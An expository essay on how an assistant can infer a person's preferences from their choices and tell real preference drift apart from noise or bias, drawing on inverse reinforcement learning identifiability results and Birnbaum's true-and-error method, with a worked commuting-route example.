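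The easiest case to check is when every ν is zero, so the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction to show that fitting choice probabilities directly is equivalent to fitting a reward of this form. On the last evening, the model gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the probability we started with. These probabilities add up to 1, and in this model the value of reaching that evening is the logarithm of the sum, which is zero. Future value therefore doesn't affect the choice on the evening before, and the same argument works back to the first evening.

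For the running record, this gives rewards of −0.29 for A and −1.39 for B in the first half, and −0.92 for A and −0.51 for B in the second. A's reward minus B's is 1.10 in the first half and −0.41 in the second, so a change in reward after evening 20 reproduces the two probabilities exactly.

A model that lets preferences drift without restriction can reproduce any policy, including one that gives probability 0.99 to whichever route the person took each evening. Under that policy, the 40 choices have a probability of about two in three, compared with about 2 in 100 billion under the best model with a single reversal. But unrestricted drift can fit any record, so the good fit is not evidence that preferences moved.

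The lemma also allows the reward to change without any change in behaviour. Suppose the person cycles along A but takes the bus along B, so B leaves the bicycle at the office. They take A with probability 0.575 every evening, which gives log-odds of 0.30. If having the bicycle at home tomorrow is worth nothing, they prefer A tonight by 0.30. If it is worth 1, and γ is 0.9, they prefer B tonight by 0.60, but the bicycle's discounted value of 0.90 still makes them more likely to take A. The person could alternate between these two cases, reversing their immediate preference every evening, and their choice probabilities would never change.

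Conversely, a person's choices can change while the reward stays the same. Suppose the bicycle is always worth 1 on a working morning. On the last evening before a holiday, there is no commute the next morning, so the probability of A falls from 0.575 to 0.35. This would look like drift to an assistant that left the holiday out of its description of the state.

One way to choose among all these sequences is to look for the one with the fewest changes, as Shehab and colleagues do.

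### When the planner is unknown

Even with that restriction, the assistant has assumed that it knows the planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It considers an assistant that knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, and so can already predict everything the person will do. The assistant must split the policy into a planner and a reward. Any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner, and a planner and a reward are compatible with the person if the planner turns that reward into the person's policy.

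Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one step, which is to choose a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives. So even a complete description of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

They single out three pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and returns the observed policy. The person has no preferences and follows a script.
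- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person never makes a mistake.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person always does what is worst for them.

To show how badly an assistant could do as a result, they use a finding from Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much less the person gets from the assistant's policy than from the best one. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose each route can be worth anything from −1 to 1. An assistant that always recommends A has a regret of 2 if A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1. Without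 assumptions about the planner, an assistant that studies the person's behaviour can't achieve a lower worst-case regret than one that tosses a coin.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't make this result go away, although it usually does for results of this kind. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Any compatible pair gives the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few extra instructions, which puts them among the simplest. Reversing the sign of a reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few instructions, so for any sensible account of a person, an almost equally simple one has them wanting the exact opposite.

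### What this means for drift

It follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that a fixed reward with a changing planner can fit any record that a changing reward with a fixed planner fits. Suppose a changing reward and a fixed planner explain a person's behaviour by producing a policy for each evening. We can instead keep any single reward fixed and, for each evening, use the planner that returns that evening's policy whatever the reward is. This produces the same policies as before, so every record has the same probability under both explanations.

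Whether we say the planner changed depends partly on how we describe the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting covers behaviour that depends on the past, because the state can include the whole history. If the state includes the date, a single planner can respond differently before and after evening 20.

The alternative planner can be an ordinary one. Suppose the person's log-odds of choosing A, based on value alone, stay at 1.10 throughout. After evening 20, an app update puts B at the top of the list, and the person's habit of tapping the first item shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards B. The probability of choosing A falls from 0.75 to 0.40, just as it would if the person had come to prefer B.

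Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle the question either. Both explanations have three parameters. The drift explanation uses a date, a gap before it and a gap after it, while the list explanation uses a date, a gap and the size of the bias. Both also give the 40 choices the same probability, so any penalty that depends only on the number of parameters leaves them tied. The assistant could test this particular bias by reordering the list, but some other change in the planner would fit whatever the assistant then observed.

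### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planners are unrealistic, because people neither ignore everything they want nor consistently pursue the opposite. We could consider only reasonable planners, and even a weak restriction helps. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational model correctly identifies the best actions whenever the planner gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely. If that describes the person throughout the record, and their probability of choosing A really fell from 0.75 to 0.40, then A was better for them at first and B was better later.

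This rules out the perverse planners, but it also rules out the person who taps the first item on a list. Most people would call that bias reasonable, in the sense that it is an ordinary human failing. Broadening the definition to include ordinary failings makes the rival explanation possible again, while a strict definition excludes that explanation by assumption. The assumption will be wrong whenever a bias is strong enough to change which option the person usually takes.

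Another suggestion is to infer people's planners by treating biases as efficient uses of limited thinking power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could provide a starting point in theory, but they think it would be extremely hard in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

The theorem also seems to conflict with everyday experience, since people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree. If a friend started taking the fast route home in the week they began a job with fixed hours, most of us would explain the change the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. They answer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions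 do not come from observation alone.

I find this answer convincing within limits, but agreement doesn't make the assumptions correct, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The theorem still applies if the assistant asks the person, because what someone says about their preferences is also behaviour. To interpret it, the assistant needs a view of when people describe themselves accurately.

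The complexity argument is easier to attack. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language that expresses the sensible account of a person in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann respond by considering only languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward, have short programs. They concede that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

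They also have no proof that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. One argument is that a full account of a person would have to include the exact size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. This suggests that there is no simple method, but one could exist that nobody has found.

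If the conjecture is false, the degenerate accounts might not be simpler than the sensible one, but they would still be among the simplest, and so would the account with the opposite reward. Simplicity still wouldn't be enough to identify the sensible account. The first theorem doesn't depend on complexity, so neither does the derivation about drift.

The remaining problem is about prior beliefs. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the probability of a policy given a reward is undefined until we say how likely each planner is. For the running record, the assistant also has to say how likely the planner is to change. Suppose it initially believes that a reordered list is three times as likely as a change in preferences, and that either one would move the probability of A from 0.75 to 0.40. Both explanations give the same probability to any given sequence of choices, so after 40 evenings,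 or any number of further evenings with the same list, the assistant will still believe that a reordered list is three times as likely.

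## Assumptions that make an answer possible

When different explanations fit the record equally well, the assistant can choose between them only by assuming something about the person or by collecting another kind of data, which requires further assumptions. Several of these assumptions, if false, lead the assistant to report drift that never happened.

### A constant rationality coefficient

One of the simplest assumptions is that β stays the same over time. The assistant doesn't need to know its value. It can infer only the product βθ from choices, but if β is constant, any change in the product must come from θ, even if only the product's overall size changes. If a person's log-odds halve for every pair of options, the assistant can conclude that their preferences are half as strong as before.

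The assumption is reasonable over a few weeks in which the person makes the same kind of choice on the same screen at the same time of day. It fails when tiredness or distraction lowers β, because the assistant then mistakes the fall for weaker preferences.

The choices can't contradict this conclusion, but they can make it less plausible. A person who stops caring about quiet has no particular reason to care less about time, cost and scenery by the same factor. If all the estimated weights shrink together, especially late at night or just after the app changes its screen, a fall in β is the more natural explanation.

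### Measuring β where the right answer is known

The assistant could instead measure β separately. Ghosal and colleagues give a person a reward to pursue, such as points for crossing tiles of certain colours, and record the person's choices. Because the researchers set the reward, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula, and they pick the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. Choices can't separate β from the scale of an unknown reward, so the researchers fix the length of every reward vector at 1. Any difference in the strength of preferences then appears as a difference in β.

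The assistant might sometimes ask the person which of the two routes would suit a friend, after spelling out the friend's wishes so that the routes differ in value to the friend by 2. If the person answers correctly 88% of the time, β is 1, and if accuracy falls to 73%, β is 0.5. Suppose the log-odds of the person's own choices meanwhile fall from 1 to 0.5. If β also fell from 1 to 0.5, the gap between the routes' values to the person stayed at 1, but if β stayed at 1, that gap halved.

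This takes a lot of questions. With 20 in each period, the estimated fall in β of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.43, so the assistant could easily miss it. With 80 in each period, the standard error would be about 0.21.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much calibration helps in a simulated grid of coloured tiles. They fitted β to 20 calibration responses, spread over four known rewards, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. They measured the results by regret, where 0 means acting as well as if the reward were known and 1 means acting no better than at random. When the simulated person chose very noisily, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the usual default of 1, and nearly as low as the true β.

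Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a person mistakenly takes a route worth 1 less than the other. Under their true reward, that choice has a probability of 0.27 if β is 1, but 0.007 if β is 5. An assistant using β = 5 would treat one slip as strong evidence against the true reward, and if its model allowed for drift, it might decide the person had changed.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a low β. That is good advice for choosing actions but less good for detecting drift, which is a change in the weights. Underestimating β did increase the error when they measured the distance between the inferred and true weights instead of regret.

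Calibration can also compensate for some systematic biases. In one simulation, the person gave too little weight to the future and too much to the most intense moments. Average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases. For a person who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, fitting β made no difference. This person's best-fitting β also varied considerably between rewards, so a value measured on the calibration tasks would not carry over to their own choices.

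The researchers also ran a study in which seven people compared pairs of paths and steered through the grid using deliberately slippery controls. A fitted β gave better results than the default for steering, and did no worse for comparisons, since people answered those almost perfectly. The study is tiny, but it illustrates why the assistant should calibrate on the same kind of choice it has to interpret, and recalibrate if the interface changes.

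The method also requires people to pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" a reward into someone's head and leave open how to estimate β without doing so.

### Preferences that change rarely

Even if β is known, unrestricted drift can explain any behaviour. Shehab and colleagues restrict it by looking for the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes that still produces the observed policy. They argue that such rewards are easier to interpret and better reflect the structure of real tasks. For people, the best argument for assuming few changes is probably that events such as a new job or a new baby are rare, and the days between them are much alike.

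Their algorithm needs the person's choice probabilities at every step and a model of the environment. It works backwards from the end:

1. Set the value of whatever follows the final step to zero.
2. Check whether a single fixed reward could produce the policies in a stretch that ends at the final step. This means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution.
3. Find the longest such stretch by repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points. This works because a reward that fits a long stretch also fits any shorter stretch within it.
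4. Record a change of reward where the stretch begins, and calculate the value of being in each state at that time.
5. Use those values as the new end point and repeat until reaching the first step.

Suppose the assistant knew that the probability of A was exactly 0.75 on the first 20 evenings and 0.40 on the last 20, and that one evening's route didn't affect the next. The algorithm would start with evening 40 alone, which one reward can explain. It would then try evenings 20 to 40, but one reward couldn't explain these because evening 20 has a different probability. Evenings 30 to 40 would pass, followed by 25 to 40, 22 to 40 and 21 to 40, so the last stretch would begin on evening 21. One reward would also explain evenings 1 to 20, so the algorithm would find a single change.

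Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a sequence of rewards that produces the same policies with the fewest possible changes, and that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The main step is to show that extending each stretch as far back as possible never requires an extra change later. No other solution can place its last change earlier than the algorithm does, and the same holds for the second-to-last change and each one before it. They also state a lemma that the values at the end of a stretch don't affect whether a fixed reward can explain it. The printed proof alters the reward only at the last step, so the reward would no longer be fixed, but applying potential shaping at every step gives the same result.

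The theorem guarantees the smallest number of changes, which may not be the true number. If preferences move in small steps, the algorithm will either report a long run of small changes or, with noisy data, merge them into a few large ones. The algorithm also takes the planner as given, so it would count the reordered list as a change in reward.

Data are a bigger problem in practice. Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent moving around a grid of 25 cells for 50 steps, with five changes of reward at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes at the right times. When it had to estimate the policy from simulated runs, it allowed for estimation error, with these average results over ten reward functions:

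| Simulated runs | Changes found (true number 5) | Agreement with the true intervals (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm never found more changes than there were, so with too little data it fails to detect drift rather than reporting drift that didn't happen. An assistant sees each evening only once, and a single choice gives almost no information about that evening's probabilities. The assistant could pool the evenings by assuming that preferences stay fixed within each block of 20. But at 90% confidence, the inequality that Shehab and colleagues use for estimation error gives a margin of 0.27 on each block's probability. Any constant probability of A between 0.48 and 0.67 falls within both blocks' margins, so the explanation with the fewest changes is that preferences stayed constant.

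### A fixed reward with a deadline

A change in behaviour does not by itself show that the reward changed, as with the cyclist on the evening before a holiday. A deadline can also change behaviour over many evenings without changing the reward function, because the rewards the person can still expect usually shrink as it approaches.

For example, suppose route A passes a café with a loyalty scheme that ends on evening 40. Each visit earns a stamp, and each stamp gives a discount worth 0.075 on every remaining evening. Apart from this, the person prefers B by 1.1. With β at 1 and no discounting of the future, the log-odds of A are

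−1.1 + 0.075 × (evenings remaining)

The probability of A falls from 0.86 on the first evening to 0.60 on evening 20 and 0.25 on evening 40, although the person's preferences never change. On average, they take A about 15 times in the first 20 evenings and 8 times in the last 20, which matches the running record. If an assistant knew these probabilities but didn't know about the stamps, the minimum-change algorithm would count 39 changes in preference, because the log-odds are different every evening.

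If the assistant does know about the deadline, it can use the changing behaviour to separate the immediate preference from the value of a stamp. A stamp is worthless on the final evening, so the log-odds of −1.1 reflect only the immediate preference. The increase of 0.075 for each extra evening remaining gives the value of a stamp. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version of this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the reward is fixed and the assistant knows β and the value of each final state, the policies leading up to the deadline determine the reward up to an added constant. The result also requires that the person can reach every state by a common time, and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state.

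The proof assumes that some fixed reward fits the behaviour. If none does, either the reward changed or the assistant has the wrong model of the person or the environment.

### The same preferences in different environments

The stamps' future value changes each evening, which makes it possible to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Changing the environment can do the same. The cyclist from earlier leaves their bicycle at the office when they take the bus along B. Their log-odds of choosing A are 0.30, and the assistant can't tell how much of that comes from wanting the bicycle at home tomorrow.

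Now suppose the buses get bicycle racks, so the bicycle comes home either way. If the probability of A falls to 0.35, the log-odds are −0.60, and this must be the immediate preference between the routes. The difference of 0.90 is the value of having the bicycle at home, 1, multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.9.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general, provided that the reward is the same in both and the environments are "value-distinguishing". To define this, they take two functions w and w̃ that assign a number to each state, and consider the equation

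w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a

In the first environment, E is the average over next states and γ is the discount rate; Ẽ and γ̃ are the same quantities in the second. Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that would leave behaviour in its own environment unchanged. The environments are value-distinguishing if the equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant. In that case, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments, so the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The result also assumes that the assistant knows β.

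If the racks arrive after evening 20, an assistant looking for drift sees one environment first and then the other. The theorem then applies only if preferences stayed the same in between, which is what the assistant is trying to find out. The fall in log-odds from 0.30 to −0.60 could also mean that the bicycle was never worth anything and the person came to prefer B.

Interleaving the environments helps. Suppose the buses have racks only on alternate evenings. Gradual drift would then affect both kinds of evening, while the value of the bicycle would appear as a steady difference between them. Each block of evenings would contain both environments, so the assistant could work out the reward separately for each block and compare the results. The assistant must still assume that preferences do not alternate with the bus timetable, but this is much more plausible than assuming that they stay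 the same for 40 evenings.

Two environments can also differ too little to be useful. If only one bus in ten had a rack, each unit of the bicycle's value would change the log-odds by 0.09 instead of 0.90. An error of 0.1 in the measured difference would then throw off the estimate of the bicycle's value by 1.1, compared with 0.11 if every bus had a rack. Cao and colleagues explain that, in general, the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward. Rawat and Rust cite later work showing that with finite data, the error in the reward depends on how different the training environments are.

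If the assistant can choose the environments, it may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can observe the person in any environment it chooses. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. A real assistant can reorder a list or hide a route, but it can't redesign the bus network, and each new environment takes time in which preferences could change. The paper also covers learners with a restricted choice of environments and only a few demonstrations.

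Observing several people at once would avoid the delay. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two or three experts who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Assuming a shared reward suits experts doing the same job, but two commuters may want different things.

### Deciding what counts as an error

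Varying the environment can show what a person responds to, but not whether they would call the response a mistake. Suppose the assistant shuffles the list of routes every evening and finds that being first adds 1.5 to a route's log-odds of being chosen. Someone who taps the first item without reading the rest may be making an error. Or they may value not having to read the list, in which case the effect belongs in θ. The choices are the same either way, so the assistant needs a judgement that doesn't come from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption.

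Such a judgement can be very informative when it is right. Rawat and Rust describe a study of where professional tennis players direct their serves. The researchers assume that a server cares only about winning the game. This lets them infer from the players' choices what the players believe about their chances, and they attribute poor choices to mistaken beliefs. If some players also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves, the researchers would count that enjoyment as a mistaken belief.

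The tennis assumption is easy to accept because the rules of the game define winning, but commuting has no such rules. An assistant will miss a real change of mind if it treats every choice of the slow route as a lapse, and it will report drift whenever a habit changes if it treats every choice as deliberate. If the person stands by the choice after the assistant points out the supposed error and gives them time to reconsider, the assistant should be less sure that it was an error. This isn't proof, since people also defend their habits.

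Economists sometimes test a model's assumptions together by using it to predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which models fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond in a field experiment. A failed prediction would show that something in the model was wrong, while a successful one supports the model as a description of behaviour. Even after a successful prediction, the assistant wouldn't know whether to count a predictable habit as a preference or a bias.

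### Keeping more than one explanation

If none of these assumptions is safe, the assistant can keep every reward that fits and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that most existing methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much worse the outcome could be if that reward is wrong.

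Suppose the assistant has narrowed the possible explanations for the running record down to two, and β is 1. Either the person now prefers B by 0.41, or they still prefer A by 1.10 and the reordered list obscures that preference. The largest possible loss is 0.41 from recommending A and 1.10 from recommending B, so A is the safer recommendation. If the assistant can randomise, recommending A 73% of the time limits the expected loss to 0.30 under either explanation.

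Lazzati and Metelli use that minimum worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. If it is too high, the assistant needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee. The approach must also start with some assumptions about the planner, because otherwise every reward would fit the data.

| Assumption | What becomes identifiable | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| β is constant over time | Changes in the strength of preferences, as well as in the trade-offs between features | All the estimated weights shrink or grow by the same factor |
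| β carries over from choices with known answers | The size of the value gaps, on the scale of the calibration task | The measured β differs from one calibration task to another |
| Preferences change rarely | The smallest number of changes that fits the exact choice probabilities | The fit needs many small changes in the same direction |
| Preferences are fixed up to a known deadline | The reward, up to a constant, if β and the final values are known | No single reward fits all the behaviour before the deadline |
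| Preferences are the same in sufficiently different environments | The reward, up to a constant, if β is known | No single reward fits every environment, or small changes in the data lead to large changes in the estimate |
| A particular behaviour is an error | Which part of the behaviour reflects θ | The person stands by the behaviour after reconsidering it |

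## Repeating choices to separate error from change

An assistant that can choose its questions can also separate noise from change by asking the same question twice in quick succession, then again on later days. If someone contradicts themselves within a few minutes, their preferences probably haven't changed, so one of the answers is likely to be an error. If they contradict themselves far more often over days or weeks than within minutes, error alone can't explain the difference.

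Psychologists use the true-and-error method to separate error from change in preference. It builds on work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, and *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a recent version. Each question appears twice in every block, with other questions in between. The central assumption is that the person's true preferences stay fixed within a block. An error is anything that makes an answer differ from the true preference at the time, such as misreading the question, forgetting part of it or pressing the wrong button.

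### The equations

Take a single choice between A and B. Let p be the proportion of blocks in which the person truly prefers A, and let e be the probability of an error. The model assumes that e is the same whichever option the person prefers, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The possible pairs of answers within a block then have these probabilities:

P(A, A) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

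P(A, B) = P(B, A) = e(1 − e)

P(B, B) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

Someone can answer A twice by preferring A and making no errors, or by preferring B and making two. To give different answers they must make exactly one error, which is equally likely whatever they prefer. The reversal rate within blocks, r, therefore depends only on e:

r = 2e(1 − e)

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If 18% of answers reverse within a block, e is 0.10.

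Now compare two answers from different blocks. If the true preference differs between the blocks with probability c, the answers reverse with probability

R = r + c(1 − 2r)

Suppose 50% of answers reverse between blocks. Error accounts for 18 points and change for the other 32. Solving for c gives 0.32 / 0.64, or 0.5, so the person's true preference differed in half of the pairs of blocks. This is more than 32% because errors hide some changes, as when a person who has come to prefer B chooses A again by mistake.

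The model also makes predictions that can fail. When one question is asked twice, it predicts that A followed by B is as common as B followed by A. When three questions are each asked twice in a block, there are 64 possible patterns of answers, and the model has only ten free parameters to fit their frequencies. Three are error rates, and seven describe how often the person holds each of the eight possible sets of preferences.

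In the Boltzmann-rational model, an error rate of 0.10 means that β times the value gap is 2.2. Birnbaum instead lets each question have its own error rate, without deriving it from a value gap. He gives the example of someone who can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. They would always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but they would still be undecided between Paris and Rome plus a dollar. A model that gives each trip a single value can't produce both results, because a dollar that settles the choice between the two Rome options would also settle the choice between Paris and Rome plus a dollar.

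Because of this flexibility, the method measures only which option the person prefers, not by how much. If β times the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1, the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.25, but the person still prefers the same option.

The 40 choices in the running record contain no repeated questions. Suppose the assistant had instead asked about the two routes twice in each of 20 blocks, and A had again received 15 of the first 20 answers and 8 of the last 20. Here are two records with those totals:

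| | First 10 blocks: A twice / B twice / one of each | Last 10 blocks: A twice / B twice / one of each | Reversals within blocks | Estimated e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent person | 7 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 5 / 2 | 3 of 20 | 0.08 |
| Inconsistent person | 5 / 0 / 5 | 2 / 4 / 4 | 9 of 20 | 0.34 |

In both records, an answer from the first half differs from an answer from the second half 55% of the time. That is 40 percentage points above the reversal rate within blocks for the consistent person, but only 10 points above it for the inconsistent person. An assistant that looked only at the totals would treat the two people identically.

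For the inconsistent person, the estimate of c is 0.10 / 0.10, or 1, which would mean that the preference always differed between the halves. One fewer reversal within blocks would lower the estimate to 0.75, and one more would make the formula divide by zero. When someone contradicts themselves almost half the time, their answers contain too little information to show whether their preferences changed.

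Even for a more consistent person, 20 blocks are too few to estimate e precisely. If the true reversal rate within blocks were 18%, 1 to 7 reversals could easily occur by chance, giving estimates of e from 0.03 to 0.23.

### How reversals depend on the time between blocks

The assistant can learn more by comparing blocks that are close together with blocks that are far apart. The table shows the expected percentage of reversals over 20 blocks for several kinds of person. In every row, e is 0.10, except the last, where the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula and the log-odds of A fall steadily from 2.2 to −2.2.

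| | Same block | 1 block apart | 5 apart | 10 apart | 15 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Preference redrawn at random for each block | 18 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One switch, after block 10 | 18 | 21 | 39 | 82 | 82 |
| One-in-ten chance of a switch after each block | 18 | 24 | 40 | 47 | 49 |
| Slow drift from A to B | 35 | 37 | 44 | 59 | 74 |

If only noise is at work, the time between answers doesn't affect how often the person reverses a choice. If the person forms a new preference for each block, reversals are more common between blocks than within one, but the distance between blocks makes no difference. If preferences persist for a while before changing, reversals become more common as the blocks get further apart.

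Slow drift and a single sudden switch both produce this rise, but the reversal rate within blocks differs between them. Someone who drifts from A to B is nearly indifferent in the middle of the record, so their rate climbs to about 50% there and then falls. For someone who switches suddenly, the rate stays at 18% throughout.

Reversal rates above 50% are particularly informative. If the true preference never changes and the person is right more often than not, answers from two blocks will differ less than half the time, even if the error rate varies from block to block. The running record has a reversal rate of 55% between halves, but 40 choices are too few to be confident that the underlying rate is above 50%.

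Birnbaum describes gradual drift with an equation that, for a single reward parameter, amounts to

θ_{t+1} = wθ_t + (1 − w)u_t

Here u_t is a new random draw for each block, and w sets how stable the parameter is. At w = 1 the parameter never changes, and at w = 0 it is redrawn in every block. At w = 0.9, 35% of any departure from the person's average remains ten blocks later. Because the equation keeps pulling the parameter back to its average, it is better suited to someone whose tastes fluctuate than to someone whose tastes change permanently, for example after starting a new job.

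### Evidence from repeated experiments

In experiments by Birnbaum and Bahra, 136 people chose between gambles in many blocks. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes a design with at least 75 other questions between consecutive blocks. Eighteen of the 136 people reversed all 20 of their answers between at least one pair of blocks. If answers in different blocks were independent, with the same probabilities throughout, the chance of a complete reversal between any given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million.

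In the most extreme case Birnbaum and Wan recount, one participant's 60 answers all fitted the same rankings of the gambles by the seventh block of the first day. A week later the participant began with similar preferences, but by the eighth block of that day all 60 answers had reversed.

People with complete reversals like these rarely contradicted themselves within a block, so choice noise is a very poor explanation. A change in preferences is a better explanation, because a small shift in how someone weighs probabilities can reverse a whole ranking of similar gambles. But a person who misunderstood the instructions halfway through, and started picking the gamble they wanted to avoid, would show the same pattern of choices.

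Birnbaum's later study followed 22 people through 30 sessions, each counted as a block, and asked every question 60 times. One set of gambles consisted of a two-in-three chance of 15 (otherwise 3), a certain 10, and a one-in-three chance of 27 (otherwise 5). Their average payments are 11, 10 and 12.33, so people whose attitudes to risk differ slightly could easily rank them differently.

Of the 22 people, 14 showed evidence that their true preferences changed. For 21 of the 22, reversals were more common between sessions that were further apart, and this correlation was statistically significant for 15. Four of the remaining seven gave answers that fitted a single set of preferences throughout, so the method should find a weak correlation for them.

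Changes in preference are probably easier to find with gambles of this kind, because the options are close in value and little depends on the choice. The study is good evidence that preferences can change over 30 sessions, but a poor guide to how often people change their minds about everyday choices such as their route to work.

### The dispute over independence

Many of these results contradict the common assumption that a person's answers to repeated questions are independent and have the same probabilities throughout. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this assumption in a 2011 study of whether preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In their model, for each choice the person draws a ranking at random from a mixture of transitive rankings. This is a version of the model that redraws θ at every choice. They put filler questions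 between related choices to help make the answers independent.

If the independence assumption holds, only the proportion of times the person chose each option matters, so far less data is needed. Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment had ten questions and 20 repetitions. Ten questions allow 1,024 patterns of answers, so a standard test that expects at least five observations of each pattern would need 5,120 repetitions. Regenwetter and colleagues argued that a full test would be difficult and that independence was the simpler assumption.

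People who choose in very different ways can have the same choice proportions. Birnbaum (2012) shows this in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* with three invented records of ten blocks, in which every proportion is 0.6. In the first, the answers are independent. In the second, the person follows one ranking of five options for six blocks and the reverse ranking for the other four. In the third, the person's preferences are circular for eight of the ten blocks. An assistant that kept only the proportions would miss the complete reversal in the second record.

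Choice proportions can still rule out some explanations. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If a person's choices came from a mixture of transitive rankings, without errors, the proportions for these three choices would therefore add up to at most 2. A person who made each choice 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no such mixture could explain. Errors weaken this test too. Someone who always prefers A to B to C, with error rates of 10% on the first two questions and 30% on the third, would have proportions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. These add up to 2.1, which is over the limit even though the person's preferences are transitive.

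The two sides also disagree about whether the true-and-error model assumes independence. Birnbaum says Cha and colleagues claimed that the model either assumes independence or is untestable. His equations show that neither is true. Suppose p is 0.5 and e is 0.10. The person chooses A half the time, so independent answers would both be A in 25% of blocks, but the model predicts 41%. The answers are correlated, even though the errors are independent, because both answers depend on the same true preference. The model is also testable, since it would fail if, for example, people answered A then B much more often than B then A.

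Birnbaum compared independence with the true-and-error model using the answers of 327 people who had each faced ten choices between gambles twice. On one of these choices, 71 people changed their answer. Independence predicts about 146, while the true-and-error model fits the data well with an error rate of 0.12. The results were similar for the other nine choices. This is good evidence for separating error from preference, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, because differences between people are enough to make each person's two answers more alike than independence predicts.

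### Testing for change by shuffling

Birnbaum tests independence within one person by counting the reversals between every pair of blocks. He first looks at the variance of these counts. Suppose there are ten questions, and the person chooses each option half the time. If the answers are independent, two blocks will differ on about five questions, with a variance of 2.5. If the person instead alternates between a set of preferences and its opposite, two blocks will differ on either none of the questions or all ten, and the variance will be about 25. He also looks at the correlation between the counts and the distance between blocks, which he calculated for the 18 people described earlier.

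To find out how large the variance and correlation could be by chance, a computer shuffles the person's answers among the blocks thousands of times, separately for each question. Shuffling keeps how often the person chose each option but removes any links between questions and any trend over time. If few of the shuffled records have a variance or correlation as extreme as the real one, independence is an unlikely explanation.

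Those 18 people took part in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. On one of its three sets of questions, the variance test was significant for four people and the correlation test for six. Eight people had a significant result on at least one test, while chance alone would produce about one significant result per test. In the clearest case, none of 100,000 shuffled records had a variance as large as the real record's.

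Simulations by Cha and colleagues suggest that their objection about unknown error rates isn't a serious problem. Birnbaum reports that they found a false alarm rate of 4.7% for his test, when the expected rate was 5%.

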